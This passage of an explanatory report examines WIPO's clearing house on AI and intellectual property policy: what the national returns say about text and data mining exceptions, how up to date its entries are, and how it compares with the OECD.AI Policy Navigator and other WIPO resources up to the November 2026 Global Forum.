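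The legal position has since changed in places. China's return cites the General Provisions, which were repealed when the Civil Code replaced them on 1 January 2021, but the Civil Code keeps the same wording in its own Article 127. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, excludes the sui generis right for data that connected products generate, such as readings from a networked machine, so Germany's description of its database right needs that qualification. Japan's 2026 code gives some people a way to ask about training data but does not give anyone ownership of that data.

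### From four returns to 44 countries

The four returns show that governments read the same question differently, but not how often this happened among the 44 countries. The sample is also unbalanced. Three of the four countries are in Asia and none is in Africa, the Americas or the Middle East, while more than half of the 44 are in Europe. All four had adopted an AI strategy by the end of 2019, whereas Brazil was still drafting one, so their returns probably give an exaggerated picture of how much policy the whole group had.

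Germany's return is the most useful guide to other countries' laws. Germany's database right and its wider mining exception both come from EU directives, which also bind the 16 other EU members on WIPO's list, so those members' laws should be broadly similar. Their ticks may still differ from Germany's, because another member state could have counted its mining exception as a law enacted for AI. Japan, Singapore and China share no such set of rules with their neighbours, so their returns are not a guide to other countries' laws in the same way.

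WIPO did not ask countries whether they allowed companies to train AI on copyrighted works, so even a complete count of the 44 returns would not show how many did in 2020. A researcher would have to read each country's copyright law to find out.

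## How policymakers can use it, and its limits

WIPO meant the clearing house to help governments learn from one another's rules and to inform the Conversation on IP and AI, but there is little published evidence of either use.

### Evidence of use

The references that are easiest to find only describe the collection. The Geneva Internet Platform lists it among WIPO's AI activities, and the August 2020 blog post on WIPO introduces its search tool, but neither discusses a law or judgment found there. One search found no government consultations that cite the clearing house, though the search did not cover scholarly articles. This is weak evidence that policymakers don't use it, because an official who finds a foreign statute through the clearing house will normally cite the statute rather than the clearing house.

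WIPO's own committee papers, which cover some of the same ground, are a better test of whether the clearing house is used as a source. WIPO's *Background Document on Patents and Emerging Technologies* (SCP/36/5, 2024) compares how patent systems treat AI inventions. The clearing house could have been a source, since it had offered a policy type for examination guidelines since 2020. Instead, the patent committee asked for a compilation of information from member states and regional patent offices, which WIPO gathered through a new request. The paper cites replies from Brazil, Chile, Germany and Portugal. Portugal is not among the 44 countries on WIPO's list of 2020 returns.

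The paper's annex lists web pages and publications on AI from WIPO and eight patent offices. It includes WIPO's 2024 policy toolkit but not the clearing house. The new request to governments suggests that the committee did not consider the clearing house's collection sufficient. WIPO's staff may still have consulted it, and a committee that wants current law has good reason to ask governments again after four years.

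### Looking for a foreign model

An official drafting a text and data mining exception may want to see how other countries have written theirs. None of the Clearing House's ten policy types, as of August 2020, was specific to copyright or to text and data mining. The best starting point would be "IP legislative measures adapted for AI", but the official would have to separate copyright measures from changes to patent law.

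If WIPO assigned labels according to governments' answers, this search would find Japan, which answered "Yes", but could miss Germany, which answered "No" and then described its exception for researchers. The official should also search by country without choosing a policy type, and look under "Other AI and IP processes and information" for consultations. Some policy models may be missing. For example, the EU directive behind Germany's wider exception also binds Ireland, but Ireland is not on the list of returns.

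The search could still save the official time. An entry based on a government's submission would give the official the title of a foreign law, which can be hard to guess, and a link. It might also name a ministry to contact.

Before borrowing any wording, the official would need to check several things:

- Is the measure in force? Singapore has enacted the exception that it described as a draft in 2020, while the UK Government gave up its preferred option in March 2026.
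- Has the law changed? Germany's return refers to a planned Section 44a, which became Section 44b.
- What are the full conditions? Japan's return leaves out the limit that protects copyright owners from unreasonable harm.
- Is the translation reliable? Japan's exception depends on what it means to "enjoy" a work, and an ordinary dictionary won't explain the legal sense of that word.
- How have courts and regulators applied it? A statute written before generative AI may not answer the official's main question.

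WIPO Lex is a sensible place to look next for the text of a statute, provided the official checks the date of the version. Case law and guidance need a separate search, preferably with help from a lawyer in the country concerned.

WIPO's copyright committee may be more useful for recent developments. WIPO's *Information Session on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a provisional programme for 21 May, set aside an hour for member states to report on their initiatives and the reasons for them. From these reports, the official could learn why a government chose a particular exception, which is rarely clear from the text of a law.

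### Relying on states for updates

WIPO invites states to report changes, but they don't have to. Copyright, patents and AI strategy often belong to different ministries, and each may assume that another has told WIPO. A government also gains little from reporting a law that its own citizens can already find.

It is unclear how far the entries have fallen behind. WIPO's page introducing the collection gives no date of last review. An older WIPO page describing the clearing house is out of date. A copy from June 2026 still says that the fourth session of the Conversation "will take place in 2021", although WIPO had held the eighth by 2023. This is evidence of poor upkeep on one introductory page, and the entries themselves could be in better condition.

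The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, divides the work of maintaining its policy collection differently. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) is a searchable collection of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contacts can add entries, OECD analysts can update them, and the OECD asks readers to report missing initiatives.

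Entries can be wrong even when analysts update them. The Navigator's entry on the United Kingdom's consultation, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the closing date in the future tense ("will close on 25 February 2025"), although a national contact added the entry in July 2025. An OECD analyst updated it in December without correcting the sentence. However, the entry shows both dates and whether a national contact or an analyst made each change, so readers can see that its last update predates the UK government's report of March 2026.

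WIPO already uses dates of this kind in its index of AI initiatives in IP offices. All nine Australian entries carry an update from September 2024 or later, and several add "last reviewed December 2025". Other entries are undated and plainly old. The index still describes the Canadian office as exploring IBM's Watson software in early 2018, and a Czech project as due to finish by the end of 2023. This suggests that upkeep of the index varies by office.

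Adding a review date to every entry in the clearing house would be a modest improvement. Officials could use the date to judge how much checking an entry needs, though it wouldn't correct entries that are out of date.

### Posting answers as received

The answers are difficult to compare because WIPO did not standardise them. Governments interpreted the questions differently, and some listed documents under the wrong one. WIPO edited SCP/36/5 more and arranged it by legal issue, so a reader can compare several offices on one point.

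One such issue is how much an inventor must disclose about an AI system. According to the paper, general flow charts without implementation details are usually insufficient under Korean guidance. The European Patent Office's guidelines of March 2024 require applicants to disclose any characteristics of the training data that a technical effect depends on, but generally not the data set itself. The paper also describes two decisions in which the office's Board of Appeal found the disclosure inadequate. One application did not explain which data were suitable for training a neural network, and the other gave no example of training data and did not say how much was needed.

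The guidelines and the decisions would fall under separate policy types in the clearing house, so the reader would have to find all the documents and work out how they relate.

An edited comparison has drawbacks, though. It covers only the subjects its writers choose. SCP/36/5 deals with patents, so it is no help with a copyright exception. A comparison also starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, and SCP/36/5 was itself an update of a 2019 paper. Writing it also required WIPO's staff to make judgements. They wrote, for example, that setting human inventions against machine inventions "appears to be too simplistic" for the debate about who counts as an inventor. That view is reasonable, but a similar remark about whether AI companies should pay for training data could look like taking sides between member states.

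The best argument for the clearing house's design is that each government describes its own law in its own words, and WIPO does not have to decide whose description is right. The original documents also let readers find mistakes, such as the statutes that Brazil listed as case law.

WIPO could still fix some weaknesses while staying neutral. It could mark a document as a draft, correct an obvious filing error or link to a newer version of a statute without commenting on the policy. It could also ask a government to confirm an answer that conflicts with a law in WIPO Lex, and the government would still decide what its answer says.

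### Documents in their original languages

An official who reads only English would need translations of almost a third of the 2020 returns, and one who reads only French or Spanish would need even more.

WIPO has language technology that could help. For its November 2026 forum on AI, WIPO offered AI interpretation in seven languages and live captions in 20, including Japanese, Korean and German. It warned that the interpretation was experimental and might be delayed or sound unnatural.

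Machine translation would be good enough for the official to see whether a document concerns copyright or patents. It would be a risky basis for drafting, where a single word can determine whether companies may use an exception. WIPO would also have to make clear that a translation on its website was not an official version of another country's law, which it could do by posting the translation beside the original with a warning.

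### Choosing between the collections

WIPO describes its 2024 toolkit, *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI*, as a guide for policymakers that introduces AI and provides a framework for identifying IP questions and possible actions. It is therefore most useful before a ministry searches the Clearing House, while it is still deciding what problem it wants to solve. The table compares what each resource offers an official drafting a text and data mining exception.

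| Resource | Subject | Signs of upkeep | Help with a mining exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | Government measures on AI and IP | No review date on its introductory page | Names of laws and links to them |
| *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* | AI policy in general | Dated entries, updated by analysts | Consultations and wider AI policy |
| WIPO's index | AI tools used by IP offices | Recent dates on some entries, none on others | None |
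| WIPO's SCP/36/5 | AI and patents | Fixed at September 2024 | None |
| WIPO's toolkit | IP policy for AI innovation | Published in 2024 | Questions to settle before drafting |

The Navigator has a wider scope and includes more information about the age of its entries. The clearing house has the advantage of focus, with policy types that separate examination guidelines from case law and database rights. An official working on copyright would benefit from searching both.

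### The clearing house in WIPO's work of 2026

The clearing house was one of the three strands of WIPO's AI work in 2020, but it had a lower profile by 2026. WIPO now lists its workstreams as an annual forum, a programme on technical infrastructure, AI tools, and the standing committees. It lists the clearing house on a separate page of resources.

The Director General, Daren Tang, set out similar priorities in his report to member states in July 2026. According to *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, he compared WIPO's AI work to the four wheels of a car: dialogue between governments, technical infrastructure, tools for IP offices and capacity building. The article argues that WIPO is moving beyond discussion and starting to design some of the systems through which AI governance will operate. The Clearing House, as a library of national documents, has no obvious place in that change, although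 it could support the dialogue and capacity building.

WIPO launched the technical programme, the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange, on 17 March 2026. It covers topics such as watermarks, rights management and standards for identifying works. A network of more than 90 experts is to begin by mapping existing copyright infrastructure and the technical problems that AI creates for it. WIPO has moved the programme's annual meeting from 2 October to 11 November.

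This work is separate from the clearing house but could matter to the same official. Under an exception like Germany's, rights holders can opt their works out of mining, and AI developers need a reliable way to recognise the opt-out. The clearing house may help the official find the legal rule, while the Interchange deals with the technology that would make the rule workable.

The Global Forum on IP and AI, held in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026, is more closely connected to the clearing house. WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* presents the event as the successor to the Conversation, which had attracted nearly 20,000 participants since 2019. The forum's standing topics include new legislation and case law. Like the clearing house, it does not set rules; WIPO's standing committees still do that.

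The change of format also affects the collection's original purpose, because governments can now present their news in person. WIPO could update the clearing house by asking speakers to submit the laws and judgments they discuss, but it has not announced such an arrangement on the Forum's page.

The news agency Xinhua reported that Tang opened the Forum with three questions: what IP should protect and encourage in the age of AI, how the IP system should adapt more quickly, and how creators, AI developers and the public can arrive at workable licensing and payment. Participants broadly agreed that AI challenges the concepts of author and inventor. The trade newspaper China Intellectual Property News listed legislation, major court rulings and licensing models among the topics.

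Neither report mentions the clearing house, but both are short and may have left out a speaker's reference to it. Its absence from the Forum's own page is more telling, because WIPO recommends the policy toolkit and a guide to generative AI to policymakers there.
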